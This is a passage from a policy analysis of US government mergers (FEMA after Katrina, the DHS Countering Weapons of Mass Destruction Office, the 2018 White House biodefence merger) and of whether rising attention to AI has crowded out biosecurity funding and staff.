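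The Senate committee concluded that state and local officials, as well as federal ones, had neglected to prepare for a disaster they knew was coming (American City & County, *Senate Homeland Security Committee*). Birkland and Waterman found that the division of responsibility between federal, state and local government caused some of the failures, but that the focus on homeland security and the reduced attention to natural hazards were at least as much to blame for the decline in the government's ability to manage disasters.

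Another possibility is that Katrina would have overwhelmed any agency. It devastated 90,000 square miles, an area about the size of the United Kingdom. The House inquiry thought that FEMA's response was in some respects its largest ever, and might have been enough for a lesser storm. But the hurricane struck when and where forecasters had predicted, and FEMA had wanted money to plan for a storm of this size.

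The 2004 hurricane season is perhaps the best evidence against blaming the merger, but it shows only that FEMA could still manage ordinary hurricanes, not that it was ready for a catastrophe. Four hurricanes hit Florida that year, after FEMA had been in the department for well over a year. Dave Liebersbach, the president of the state emergency managers' association, later called the response a success, but he credited programmes from before the merger. He warned in April 2005 that the government would fail if the same thing happened five years later. FEMA's officials had noticed problems during the season and started seven projects to fix them. The budget office was expecting revised proposals for four of these on 26 August 2005, three days before Katrina reached the Gulf Coast.

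The hardest explanation to rule out is that the country's political priorities had changed. After September 2001, Congress and the president wanted to spend money on counterterrorism, and they might have pushed FEMA in that direction even if it had stayed independent. *A Tale of Two Federal Emergency Management Agencies* compares FEMA's poor record under Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush with its better one under Clinton. Its performance seemed to suffer when its national security and disaster staff worked in separate divisions with little contact, and when it was under pressure to favour security. FEMA was independent throughout this period, but it already combined the two missions. The comparison therefore suggests that security can crowd out disaster work within a single agency, even one outside a larger department, especially if the teams rarely talk to each other.

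The Senate inquiry found "no evidence that the merger itself was indeed the problem" and blamed decisions by the department's leaders. For agenda crowding, the merger is hard to separate from those decisions, because Ridge could move FEMA's grants to a terrorism office only once FEMA was in the department. There is strong evidence that terrorism came to dominate FEMA's preparedness work, but weaker evidence that hurricane planning lost its money as a result. Nobody can say with much confidence that an independent FEMA would have saved more lives in New Orleans.

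### The protections of 2006

Some members of Congress wanted to make FEMA independent again. The Senate committee preferred to replace it with a stronger agency inside the department, according to Government Technology's *Hurricane Katrina Report and Recommendations Pass Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee*. Senators argued that a single department could send the Coast Guard and other staff to help in a disaster, and that states shouldn't have to deal with one system for storms and another for attacks. In *Senate Hearing 109-974*, the committee's chairman, Susan Collins, called for reuniting FEMA's staff with preparedness resources such as grants.

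Congress kept FEMA's name and left the agency in the department. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Emergency Management Policy Changes After Hurricane Katrina* explains that the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of October 2006 reorganised FEMA and clarified its mission. The act returned most preparedness work to FEMA and made it a distinct entity that the secretary cannot reorganise. The secretary cannot substantially reduce FEMA's functions, or its ability to carry them out, without a new law. The secretary also cannot divert FEMA's assets to another part of the department for continuing use. FEMA's administrator must have experience in emergency management and at least five years as an executive.

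These rules are much more specific than the 2002 law's instruction not to diminish other functions, which had failed within about a year. The founding treaty of a merged international institution could include similar limits to prevent its director from transferring biosecurity staff to the AI division. But member states could still give biosecurity a smaller budget.

The protection seems to have worked at first. According to the Rockefeller Institute, the administration's actions between 2001 and 2006 had undermined civilian emergency management, but by 2008 the changes had been moderated and in some respects thwarted. But the act still lets the department transfer FEMA's money if it follows the annual spending laws, and in 2019 the department moved $155 million from the disaster relief fund to pay for immigration hearings near the Mexican border. In May 2025 the department put FEMA under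 David Richardson, the head of its office for weapons of mass destruction, who had no background in managing disasters. The president never nominated Richardson as administrator, so the Senate never had to decide whether he met the act's requirements.

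## One US office for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, 2017 to 2026

In December 2017 the Department of Homeland Security merged two of its small offices. The Domestic Nuclear Detection Office tried to stop smugglers from bringing in nuclear and radioactive material, and the Office of Health Affairs dealt with biological and chemical threats. Together they became the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction (CWMD) Office, which Congress broke up in April 2026. Few other mergers have put nuclear and biological work so directly under one director. But the office mostly bought detectors and trained local officials, so it is better evidence about money and attention than about inspection or regulation.

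### A merger built around the nuclear office

The department proposed the merger in June 2015, after Congress told it to review its programmes on weapons of mass destruction. GAO examined the plan in 2016 and found that the department had not fully assessed what problems the merger might create, had not compared the costs with the benefits, and had consulted few outsiders. GAO asked the department to finish this analysis and make it available. The department refused, saying the work would be "duplicative, unnecessary, and potentially disruptive".

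The department did accept GAO's advice on how to manage a merger, and later set up at least 17 working groups to collect employees' views. In October 2017 it told Congress that it would create the office under its existing powers to reorganise. GAO repeated its warning on 7 December, two days after the office opened. Congress wrote the office into law a year later, although nobody had made a full estimate of what either side might lose in the merger.

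The nuclear office was much larger than the health office. For 2018 the department asked for about $330 million for nuclear detection and $111 million for the health office, according to GAO's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022). The nuclear office assessed where smugglers might get through, then bought detectors for border officers, the Coast Guard and local police. In Defense Daily's *New CWMD Office Will Integrate Chem-Bio Needs Into DNDO Business Model*, an official said the merged office would build on this work and apply it to chemical and biological detection. James McDonnell, who had run the nuclear office since early 2017, became head of the merged office in May 2018.

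This method suits biology less well because an air sampler finds a pathogen only after someone has released it, while a detector can find a bomb in a shipping container in time to prevent an attack. The health office's staff had worked mainly with public health officials on preparedness and response, while the nuclear staff had worked with physicists and police on detection and prevention. Former staff of the health office told GAO that they felt largely subsumed under the nuclear office's leaders and could not pass on practices that had worked for them.

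### BioWatch and its failed replacements

The health office's largest programme was BioWatch, which the department started in 2003 after letters containing anthrax killed five people. About 600 devices in more than thirty areas draw air through filters. Every day, technicians take the filters to laboratories, which test for five biological agents. In *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a GAO statement to Congress, Currie (2021) said it takes 12 to 36 hours after a device captures an agent to know whether there is a threat.

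BioWatch had problems long before the merger. By 2015 GAO had counted 149 false alarms. One, in August 2008, led to six hours of tense meetings about whether terrorists had released the bacterium that causes tularemia where Barack Obama was about to accept the Democratic nomination. The department had never set technical requirements for the system, so it lacked reliable information about what kinds of attack BioWatch could detect. In 2009 the department approved an automatic replacement without properly studying the alternatives, and in April 2014 it cancelled the purchase because the benefits did not clearly justify the cost.

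McDonnell tried again with a system called Biological Detection for the 21st Century, or BD21. Sensors would shine fluorescent light on particles in the air and sound an alarm for any that looked dangerous, and officials would then check with handheld devices. McDonnell hoped to confirm an attack in under three hours and to install as many as 9,000 devices by 2025. The department installed the first in December 2018.

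By then the department's own scientific staff had commissioned a report on the technology from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, a copy of which the Los Angeles Times (2019) obtained. In tests at an Army facility, the sensors detected small particles of viral material in eight of 168 attempts. Four of the devices failed to detect fine, unclumped anthrax spores, which a skilled attacker would probably use. The report also advised against the handheld devices, because civilian officials would not order an evacuation without a laboratory test. McDonnell admitted that the results raised concerns but expected to fix the problems during the rollout. He described his approach as "reining in the scientists a little bit".

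The technology did not improve quickly enough. GAO's *Biodefense* warned in 2021 that pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can produce the same signal as a biological weapon. The department hoped to train software to recognise unusual readings, but nobody had used such software to detect pathogens in a city. In June 2022 the department paused the replacement programme to reassess it, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold*. BioWatch, which had been set up in a hurry more than twenty years earlier, was still running when the office closed.

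### What the nuclear side lost

The nuclear programmes suffered some of the worst cuts after the merger, which suggests that nuclear work had not crowded out biology. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration has gutted programs aimed at detecting weapons of mass destruction* (2019) drew on interviews with more than thirty current and former employees and contractors. It reported that the staff of the nuclear forensics centre, which helps trace smuggled material to its source, had fallen from about fourteen to three. McDonnell had disbanded a division that worked with the IAEA against smuggling abroad. More than 100 specialists in nuclear and radiological threats had left or moved to jobs unrelated to their expertise.

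Training shrank too. One unit had helped lead as many as twenty exercises a year with state and local authorities, but it took part in fewer than ten in 2018. The office also cut back a "red team" that tested whether local officials could find, for example, a nuclear device in a suitcase. It stopped updating a combined assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks, although a presidential directive required an update at least every two years. The department replied briefly that it had restructured some programmes to deal with threats better and remove duplication.

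Adam Schiff, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, called the cuts a "dereliction of duty", the Los Angeles Times reported. The leaders of both parties on the House and Senate homeland security committees wrote to the department asking for an explanation, according to HSToday's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Homeland Security Committee Leaders Press DHS on Reported Changes*.

The office left $162.2 million unspent in 2018, about 40% of what Congress had given it, so money was not the main constraint. Current and former officials blamed staff departures and indecision over the new priorities. GAO found similar confusion in Securing the Cities, a programme that gives local authorities radiation detectors and training. McDonnell wanted other federal agencies to take over part of it, but they did not intend to. The office had also done no analysis to justify the change.

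Morale collapsed after the merger. The nuclear office had ranked 11th among comparable federal offices as a place to work in 2014, but the merged office came last in 2018, at 415th. In a 2019 survey it scored 37.6 for employee engagement, almost twenty points below the next worst part of the department. Only 14% of its staff had a high level of respect for its senior leaders. That rose to 46% in 2020, but in 2022 the office ranked 430th out of 432, according to Sherman (2024) in *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, another statement for GAO. Staff blamed clashing cultures and frequent changes of leader, and the office had no permanent assistant secretary between its formal establishment in December 2018 and August 2023.

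### Did biology lose because of the merger?

The budget figures give little support to agenda crowding. The department's inspector general, DHS OIG (2021), found that BioWatch received an average of $76 million a year from 2018 to 2020. When Congress broke up the office in 2026, it gave $84 million to a "Biological Support Program", which appears to include BioWatch. The increase probably did not keep up with inflation, but the $84 million was the largest single item in the package. The programmes that were clearly for nuclear detection, Securing the Cities and the large detection systems at ports, received about $74 million. Much of the remaining money paid for research, planning and staff in several fields at once, so nobody can calculate each field's exact share.

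BioWatch's replacement would probably have failed in a separate office too. The health office had spent years on the earlier automatic detector and got no further. In both attempts, it was hard to tell a few dangerous particles from everything else in city air. The department also made similar management mistakes both times, choosing a solution before it had enough evidence that the solution would work.

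The merger may still have made the second attempt worse. BD21 closely resembled radiation checks at ports, where a large monitor sounds an alarm and an officer identifies the source with a handheld device. McDonnell, who came from the nuclear office, may have trusted that sequence more than biologists would have. This is only a guess, because the health office had also wanted faster automatic detection, and the Army used similar biological sensors. But a separate health office would at least have had a director whose main subject was biology.

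There is a stronger case that the merger weakened chemical work. From 2010 to 2015 the health office had run a pilot programme to help five areas, including Baltimore and Houston, prepare for a chemical disaster, and the department kept in touch with them afterwards. In 2021 local officials from these areas told GAO that they had heard nothing from the CWMD Office since 2018. State and local officials in several programmes said communication had declined partly because their old contacts left after the merger. But the new office also led work on the department's first chemical defence strategy, published in 2019, after GAO had found that several parts of the department were buying detectors and helping local authorities separately.

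Leadership is the best single explanation for what went wrong between 2017 and 2019, since the same director oversaw the cuts to nuclear work and the push for unreliable biological sensors. In a combined office, a bad decision by the director could harm both fields. This hazard is different from crowding, because biological work did not lose money to nuclear work.

### The defence of the office

The office improved after its first years. Securing the Cities grew from five areas to thirteen. In 2021 the office supported more than 100 BioWatch exercises and drills, and its biosurveillance centre sent more than 635 reports to federal, state and local agencies. Border and Coast Guard officials told GAO that equipment and software from the office helped them find smuggled nuclear material. The office had stopped analysing gaps in nuclear detection, work that the Defense Department valued and no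 other agency did, but GAO (2022) later recorded that the office had adopted a procedure to resume it.

Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office from 2023 to 2025, defended it in the Hill article *The US can't afford to dismantle DHS's Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*. Local officials in Seattle had told her that the committees overseeing BioWatch were the only place where public health and public safety leaders met regularly. She wrote that this group was the first to detect COVID-19 in the United States, and that the contacts made through BioWatch helped the right people act fast.

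BioWatch's samplers did not find the virus, as Callahan acknowledged. The first confirmed American case was a traveller who went to a clinic north of Seattle in January 2020, and a federal laboratory ran the test. The committees therefore probably contributed by helping officials respond. According to a statement in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 117-520*, BioWatch and BD21 had also improved coordination between federal and local officials, though they had not measurably improved the detection of biological threats. In GAO's interviews, local officials in all five BioWatch groups praised their regional coordinators. But BioWatch had worked with cities since 2003, so this coordination is a better argument for keeping the programme than for having merged it with nuclear detection.

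In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told the department to study how people might misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and how AI might help counter them. The CWMD Office led the study. According to the resulting 2024 report, AI could lower the barriers for attackers at every level of skill, and weaknesses in existing rules on biological and chemical security could add to the danger. Callahan described this as a future concern, saying AI could "eventually" put complex weapons within reach of groups other than governments.

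This case shows that an office for older threats can take up AI without merging with an AI agency. It doesn't test whether AI would crowd out biology, because AI remained a subject of study. None of the items Congress redistributed in 2026 was for AI.

### How the office ended

The 2018 law that established the office set its authority to expire after five years. In December 2023, the House debated a bill that would extend the authority and require a report on improving morale (Congressional Record, 2023). The House passed the extension without opposition, but it did not become law in time, and the authority lapsed that month. About two dozen employees, or a tenth of the staff, left over the next six months, according to Federal News Network's *How one DHS office is trying to bounce back amid low morale*. Congress still kept funding the office, providing $409.4 million for fiscal 2025.

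The lapse may have made the office easier to close. In 2025 Talking Points Memo reported that the department and the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, were about to close it. The report attributed the choice to a quirk of the office's legislative history that reduced the legal obstacles, rather than to its performance. The administration's 2026 budget then proposed dissolving the office and moving its work to other parts of the department.

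Congress largely agreed in the spending act of 30 April 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) lists where the work and money went. The totals below are sums of its rounded figures.

| Recipient | Main work received | Funding for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FEMA | Biological support, Securing the Cities, training, operational support | $217m |
| Department headquarters | Risk and detection planning, biosurveillance centre | $57m |
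| Science and Technology Directorate | Research, detector development, forensics | $54m |
| Customs and Border Protection | Radiation monitors and portable detectors | $42m |
| Coast Guard | Portable detectors | $2m |
| Secret Service | Portable detectors | $1m |
| Transportation Security Administration | Portable detectors | $1m |
| Total | | $374m |

The total is about $35 million, or 9%, below the office's 2025 funding. The seven recipients received uneven shares, with FEMA getting 58% of the money and most of the identifiable biological work.

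Staffing had fallen much further, from 249 employees at the end of fiscal 2022 to 200 at the end of fiscal 2025 and 137 at the end of March 2026. Almost a third of the remaining staff had left in the six months before Congress passed the act. The published totals do not separate biologists from nuclear specialists, but losses this large probably weakened both groups.

### A single point of failure?

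A single point of failure is a shared part whose loss stops at least two functions. The expiry date comes close to being one, because the lapse of one law left chemical, biological and nuclear work on the same weak legal footing. Two offices under separate laws would have been harder to close together. But the lapse did not stop the work, and the closure has not obviously stopped it either. Congress moved each main programme elsewhere and funded it. The closure therefore does not meet the definition so far.

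McDonnell's tenure fits the definition slightly better. When the office stopped updating its combined risk assessment, chemical, biological and nuclear planners all lost it at once. But the department had produced a combined assessment before the merger, and McDonnell already ran the nuclear office, so some of the damage might have happened anyway. The merger mainly extended his authority to biology.

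The dispersal should reassure anyone who worries that a failed merger can't be undone, and some of the transfers may be improvements. Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, thought it sensible to give radiation monitors to the border agency that uses them, and training to FEMA, which already runs much of the department's training. But a civil service coordinator has replaced the assistant secretary, and Coyle expects this to leave work on these threats with much less influence in the department. Budgeted money also doesn't prove that experienced teams have survived the move.

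An international institution would be harder to break up safely, because states that let a merged treaty lapse might have to negotiate inspection rights again. Keeping the older treaties in force alongside a merged agency would reduce this risk.

The administration's 2027 budget request would bring much of the work back together in a new office at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects computer networks and critical infrastructure. The new office would handle strategy, intelligence, biosurveillance, research and grants, while the border agency would buy large radiation detectors and other users would buy their own portable ones. The administration sent the request to Congress 27 days before the act that dispersed the original office, so the request was not a response to problems with the dispersal. CISA would take on this biological and nuclear work while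 shrinking. The same budget would cut 867 of its positions, almost a quarter of the total, according to AFCEA's *U.S. Administration Proposes $707 Million Cut in CISA Programs*.

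## Biosecurity money and attention as AI became a priority

The CWMD Office never had a budget for AI, so the White House and the largest charitable funders are a more direct test of whether funding AI work reduces funding for biosecurity. They worked on biological threats before AI became a priority and have since had to divide staff and money between the two fields.

AI's rise as a priority could affect biosecurity money and attention in three ways, and more than one can happen at once. In substitution, biosecurity loses money or staff because AI gains them, which is called agenda crowding when it happens inside one institution. In carrying, fear of AI-assisted attacks brings new money to biosecurity. In narrowing, biosecurity money moves to AI-related biology from disease surveillance, laboratories and natural outbreaks, so these areas can lose funding even if the biosecurity total does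 not fall.

### The White House merger of 2018

In a 2018 merger unrelated to AI, the White House put disease and weapons proliferation under one director, as a merged international institution might.

The National Security Council (NSC) staff advises the president and coordinates the work of departments. In 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the Obama administration added a directorate for global health security and biodefence, led by Beth Cameron. The directorate monitored outbreaks, such as a deadly strain of flu in China, and pressed departments to prepare for the next epidemic. In May 2018, after John Bolton became national security adviser, the Trump White House merged it with two other directorates, one for arms control and nonproliferation and one for terrorism with weapons of mass destruction.

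Cameron criticised the decision in The Washington Post's *I ran the White House pandemic office. Trump closed it* (2020), published as the coronavirus spread. She wrote that the White House had no clear structure for overseeing the response when the virus emerged, and "lost valuable time" as a result. She argued that a separate directorate would have pushed agencies to expand testing and prevent shortages of protective equipment. But she acknowledged that biological experts still worked in the White House and that the closure's full impact was "impossible to assess". She also couldn't tell whether Bolton had wanted to make pandemics a lower priority or just to shrink the NSC.

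Tim Morrison, who ran the merged directorate for a year, replied in *No, the White House didn’t ‘dissolve’ its pandemic response office* that the three subjects obviously overlapped and that the combined team was stronger because experts in related fields worked together. The NSC staff had quadrupled since the Clinton years, to nearly 400, and officials of both parties thought it too large. Morrison said later cuts left the biodefence staff untouched. That staff drafted the National Biodefense Strategy of 2018 and coordinated the American response to an Ebola epidemic in Congo.

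Cameron and Morrison were each defending an office they had run, but they disagree less than they seem to. Both say that the biologists stayed. After the merger, their director had to deal with nuclear and chemical weapons as well as disease. If the merger crowded out pandemic work, that work would have lost some of the director's time and access to the president, but neither article has evidence about how the director spent that time.

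Some of the criticism came before anyone knew of the new virus. In November 2019, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, urged the White House to restore the directorate, according to *The Truth About the Charge That Trump ‘Eliminated’ White House Pandemic Office* (Lucas, 2020). Lucas also reports Morrison's argument that the merger removed layers of reporting, which could have sped up warnings.

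Two official reviews found problems with coordination after the merger. From January to August 2019 the health department ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion, which simulated a flu pandemic that killed 586,000 Americans. A draft report that October, as summarised by KFF Health News, described the federal government as underfunded, underprepared and uncoordinated. GAO reviewed how departments were carrying out the 2018 biodefence strategy. It credited the strategy with bringing natural, accidental and deliberate threats together, but found that officials were unsure how they would make joint decisions. These findings fit Cameron's account, since coordination was the old directorate's main job. But neither review tested the effect of the merger, and coordination may have been just as poor before it.

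A review of the COVID-19 response could narrow the question further by establishing when the NSC's biologists first raised the alarm, how long the warning took to reach the president, and whether other business delayed it. If the warning arrived promptly and the president or the agencies failed to act on it, a separate directorate would probably have made little difference. But even a thorough review could not show how the same president would have treated a separate directorate's advice.

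### From thirty staff to almost none

Under President Biden, Congress required the White House to have a separate Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. The office peaked at 15 employees in 2024, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. By the end of Biden's term, as many as 30 people in the White House worked on biological security, former officials told the Washington Post in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026).

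Officials were already worried about AI as this team grew. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes a visit to the White House by the biochemist Rocco Casagrande. He brought a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could start a pandemic if assembled correctly. An AI chatbot had given him the recipe. Biden's 2023 order on AI called for stronger biological safeguards, and a 2024 policy was meant to make companies screen buyers of genetic material.

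Biosecurity staffing therefore peaked while fear of AI was rising, the opposite of what we would expect from substitution. But this isn't strong evidence of carrying, because COVID-19 is a simpler explanation for the growth. A workshop summary from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's Center for Global Security Research (2026) says that two years earlier biosecurity policy had "a clear sense of direction and momentum" as policymakers responded to the pandemic.

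The team shrank quickly after Trump returned to office. The last of the pandemic office's staff had left by the end of June 2025, according to the website Think Global Health. Gerald Parker, who led a small biosecurity team at the NSC, resigned in July. At times nobody in the White House worked only on biosecurity. The people who filled in included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from the research organisation RAND and two CIA employees with little expertise in the field.

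Policy also slowed down. Trump set an August 2025 deadline for a new version of the screening policy, but a year later it had not appeared. New rules on research that makes pathogens more dangerous also missed their deadlines. A former official blamed constant turnover among the people responsible.

AI is a poor explanation for these losses. The administration was cutting the NSC and much of the federal workforce, and in 2025 its AI team was trying to remove barriers to AI development. The administration had also revoked Biden's AI order, including its call for biological safeguards. Oversight of both AI and biosecurity weakened, so it is hard to argue that one grew by taking from the other.

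Views also differ on how much the reorganisation mattered. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* points out that presidents have organised this work differently for a century, and that a separate pandemic office had divided pandemic preparedness from the rest of biodefence. Moving the work into the NSC could therefore have been an improvement. But the article accepts that the staff cuts were a loss and calls for more NSC staff. Judging the reorganisation separately from staffing is perhaps also the fairest way to read 2018, when the White House reorganised the work too but, if Morrison is right, kept the biologists.

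### What brought the staff back

The rebuilding in 2026 had two causes. In early July the White House chose Sara Brenner, a former Food and Drug Administration official, to run the pandemic office, and Rachel Idowu, an epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 Ebola epidemic, returned to the NSC. A spokesperson said that Brenner would help with "the multiple ongoing outbreaks". Ebola was spreading in Congo, and the United States had recently had a record measles outbreak. The stated reason for reviving the office was therefore natural disease.

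Fear of AI had more influence on policy work. In the spring of 2026 new AI models proved able to break into computer networks, and the administration became more willing to oversee them. The Inquirer reported that by August OpenAI had given a series of briefings on biological risks to the White House and half a dozen agencies. The White House was also starting an initiative that involved its cybersecurity office and a senior health official. In October Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord that covers biosecurity among other risks, according to Panjabi's *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026).

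This is some evidence that attention to AI brings attention to biosecurity with it, but so far it consists mostly of meetings and promises. The two appointments in July also fell far short of thirty people. One former official told NOTUS that Brenner and Idowu would have to be "very selective" about their priorities. In a team that small, time spent on AI could leave less for Ebola.

An example from 2023 suggests that a larger team could do both, since officials who can judge an ambiguous outbreak would be useful in either case. Bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked Panjabi whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi's team had already agreed to treat sustained spread between people as the sign of an emergency. They checked data from nearby emergency rooms, found nothing unusual and advised waiting. Panjabi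 now wants the government to agree on similar signs for AI, such as someone ordering a dangerous AI-designed sequence from a DNA company.

### Federal budgets

No single agency is responsible for biosecurity in the United States, so there is no single budget to follow. The agencies involved had more than $20 billion between them in 2024, according to the trade magazine Leader's Edge (2025), but that figure is too broad to show a trend. The Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank, added up biodefence spending across departments and found that the total peaked in 2024 and fell slightly in 2025. The Inquirer, which reported the finding, did not give the dollar amounts.

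Individual budgets have moved in different directions. The core budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was $9.227 billion for 2026, a cut of 0.2%, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In the Pentagon's chemical and biological defence programme, HigherGov's *Chemical and Biological Defense Program* shows one line for advanced development rising from $192 million in 2022 to a requested $247 million for 2026, while a second line fell from $117 million to $67 million. The two lines together rose by 2% in four years, which is less than inflation.

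The administration's requests for 2027 are much harsher. It asked for $5.485 billion for the CDC's core work, 41% less than in 2026, although part of the drop comes from moving programmes elsewhere. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), which prepares for health emergencies, would get $3.3 billion, a cut of $355 million. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research, would lose 13% of their funding.

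Of the federal figures, these requests come closest to showing AI replacing biosecurity as a funding priority. Duke University's *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request* notes that the same budget makes AI a priority. But that priority is American leadership in AI, and money to develop AI does little for its oversight. The cut to ASPR may also have a broader cause. According to Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026), the administration wanted to cut all non-defence spending by 10% and raise defence spending by 42%, to $1.5 trillion. ASPR's cut is almost exactly the non-defence average, so the general reduction could explain it without any shift of money to AI.

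The reasons officials gave also had little to do with AI. According to the newsletter Pandora Report (2025), they defended cuts to preparedness in 2025 by arguing that states could do the work better. That year's budget request also included an increase from $19 billion to $25 billion for the agency that maintains nuclear weapons. An opinion article in Infection Control Today (2026) criticised the NIH's leaders for no longer treating biodefence and pandemic preparedness as a priority.

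Presidents' requests are also a poor guide to what agencies receive. Congress rejected or softened most of the cuts proposed the previous year. Faust (2026), in *The President's 2027 Budget wants the destroy the CDC again*, expected Congress to reject the plan to reorganise the health department again. The requests show what the administration wanted, but enacted budgets did not collapse as White House staffing did.

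### Grants from Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety and also a large funder of biosecurity. It is a small-scale version of a merged institution because one executive leads its grantmaking in both areas, and they compete for some of the same money.

Grants in both fields slightly more than doubled from 2024 to 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field rose from $168 million to $351 million, and biosecurity grants rose from $30 million to $65 million. Biosecurity's share of the combined total went from 15% to 16%.

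Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion to AI in 2026 and had already committed more than $150 million to biosecurity that year. The AI figure covers the full year and the biosecurity figure covers only part of it, so comparing them directly would understate biosecurity's share. If the biosecurity figure ran to the end of August and grants continued at the same rate, the year's total for biosecurity would be about $225 million, or 18% of the combined total. This projection is rough because large grants arrive unevenly. For example, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

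| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | – | – | $168m | $351m | Over $1bn expected |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | – | – | $30m | $65m | Over $150m in part of the year |
| Biosecurity's share of the two | – | – | 15% | 16% | About 18% if the pace holds |
| CDC core budget | – | – | – | $9.248bn | $9.227bn |
| Two Pentagon chemical and biological defence lines | $308m | $346m | $322m | $316m | $314m requested |
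| White House biosecurity staff | – | – | Up to 30 | None at times | Two in July |

A dash marks a year without a comparable figure. The gaps in 2022 and 2023 matter most for the grants, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and the first rush of interest in AI followed. If biosecurity lost money to AI in those two years, the later figures would not show it, and the growth since 2024 might partly be a recovery.

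The shares also depend on what counts as AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) uses a narrower definition, counting only grants made by its technical AI safety team, which rose from $46 million to $157 million. By that definition, biosecurity's share of the combined total fell from 39% to 29% in a year. But biosecurity grants more than doubled in dollars on either count, so the smaller share isn't a sign that AI safety crowded out biosecurity.

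Biosecurity could grow alongside AI because there was more money for almost everything. Coefficient Giving's total giving rose by more than half in 2025, to over $1 billion, and nearly every one of its funds had a larger budget for 2026. AI may even be helping to pay for this, since the letter describes an expected surge of new philanthropy from the AI boom. A funder whose budget is growing this fast rarely has to choose between causes. Coefficient Giving's experience is a much weaker guide to what would happen at an international agency whose member states freeze its budget, as the IAEA's have, because that agency would have to make such choices every year.

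Coefficient Giving describes staff time, rather than money, as the main limit on its work, and it is still hiring. The grants and new organisations it highlights are nearly all in AI. They include $160 million for a single AI research organisation, roughly as much as all the biosecurity grants it had reported for 2026. Attention could therefore be shifting towards AI while both budgets rise. Figures for how many staff work on each subject, or how many good biosecurity proposals are awaiting review, would help settle this.

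### Which pattern the evidence supports

Substitution has the weakest support. Coefficient Giving's grants for the two subjects rose together. Federal biosecurity staffing and spending peaked in 2024, when officials were already worried about AI, and fell in 2025, when the administration was less interested in overseeing AI. The change of president explains this much better than competition between the two subjects does. But substitution could still be happening on a smaller scale. Without AI, Coefficient Giving might have given biosecurity $100 million in 2025 instead of $65 million, and no one could tell from its published totals.

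There is better evidence that interest in AI has brought money to biosecurity, at least from private funders. In a 2026 call for biosecurity proposals, Coefficient Giving gave progress in AI as a main reason for the work and warned that AI could help people develop new biological weapons. AI companies have also paid for some biosecurity work directly. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, lists 11 projects that share more than $5 million, including one at the California Institute of Technology that uses AI to detect biological threats. Some of this money would probably have gone to biosecurity anyway, since Coefficient Giving had a biosecurity programme years before ChatGPT.

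In government, it is still mostly a hope that concern about AI will bring money to biosecurity. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), to which Cameron contributed, argues that the danger of AI-assisted attacks justifies a national monitoring system, with wastewater tests and a network of laboratories that would sequence pathogens. A dedicated trust fund would pay for the monitoring and give states matching grants. According to *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026), a RAND report similarly treats public health preparedness as a way to deter attackers. If Congress funded these plans out of fear of AI, defences against natural outbreaks would improve too.

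Mauroni, in *U.S. Biopreparedness Needs Direction, But Does This Study Provide It?*, doubts that this strategy works. He argues that public health advocates have tried and failed for years to win money by calling their work biodefence. Enacted budgets so far give his view some support, since the CDC's budget was flat in 2026 despite two years of warnings about AI. But the administration's concern about AI and biology grew mainly in spring and summer 2026, after Congress had settled most of that year's spending, so the 2027 budget will be a fairer test.

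Narrowing is the hardest pattern to judge, because few budgets separate AI-related biology from the rest. Some recent US decisions are consistent with it. Just Security reported that the administration cut staff at the CDC's Center for Global Health and eliminated a global health security team at the US Agency for International Development. These staff helped other countries find outbreaks early. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is using AI to study billions of possible changes to antibodies. But the administration cut the outbreak teams as part of a wider reduction in health and foreign aid staff, and there is no sign that their money went to AI projects.

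Health officials' estimates of need also cover a fairly broad range of threats. In ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), which covers 2025 to 2029, about 65% of the estimated need is for emerging infectious diseases and for work that would help against any threat. This shows that health officials have not narrowed their plans, but it doesn't show what Congress will fund, because the document assesses need and does not request money.

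Coefficient Giving has narrowed its stated aim more than its methods. Its 2026 call for proposals is about engineered threats, but its biosecurity strategy relies on protective equipment such as respirators, buildings that limit the spread of disease, systems that can detect any pathogen, and medicines that companies can develop quickly. All of these would also help in a natural pandemic. Work that helps only with ordinary outbreaks, such as training local disease investigators, fits the strategy less well, and the US government has been cutting this kind of work.

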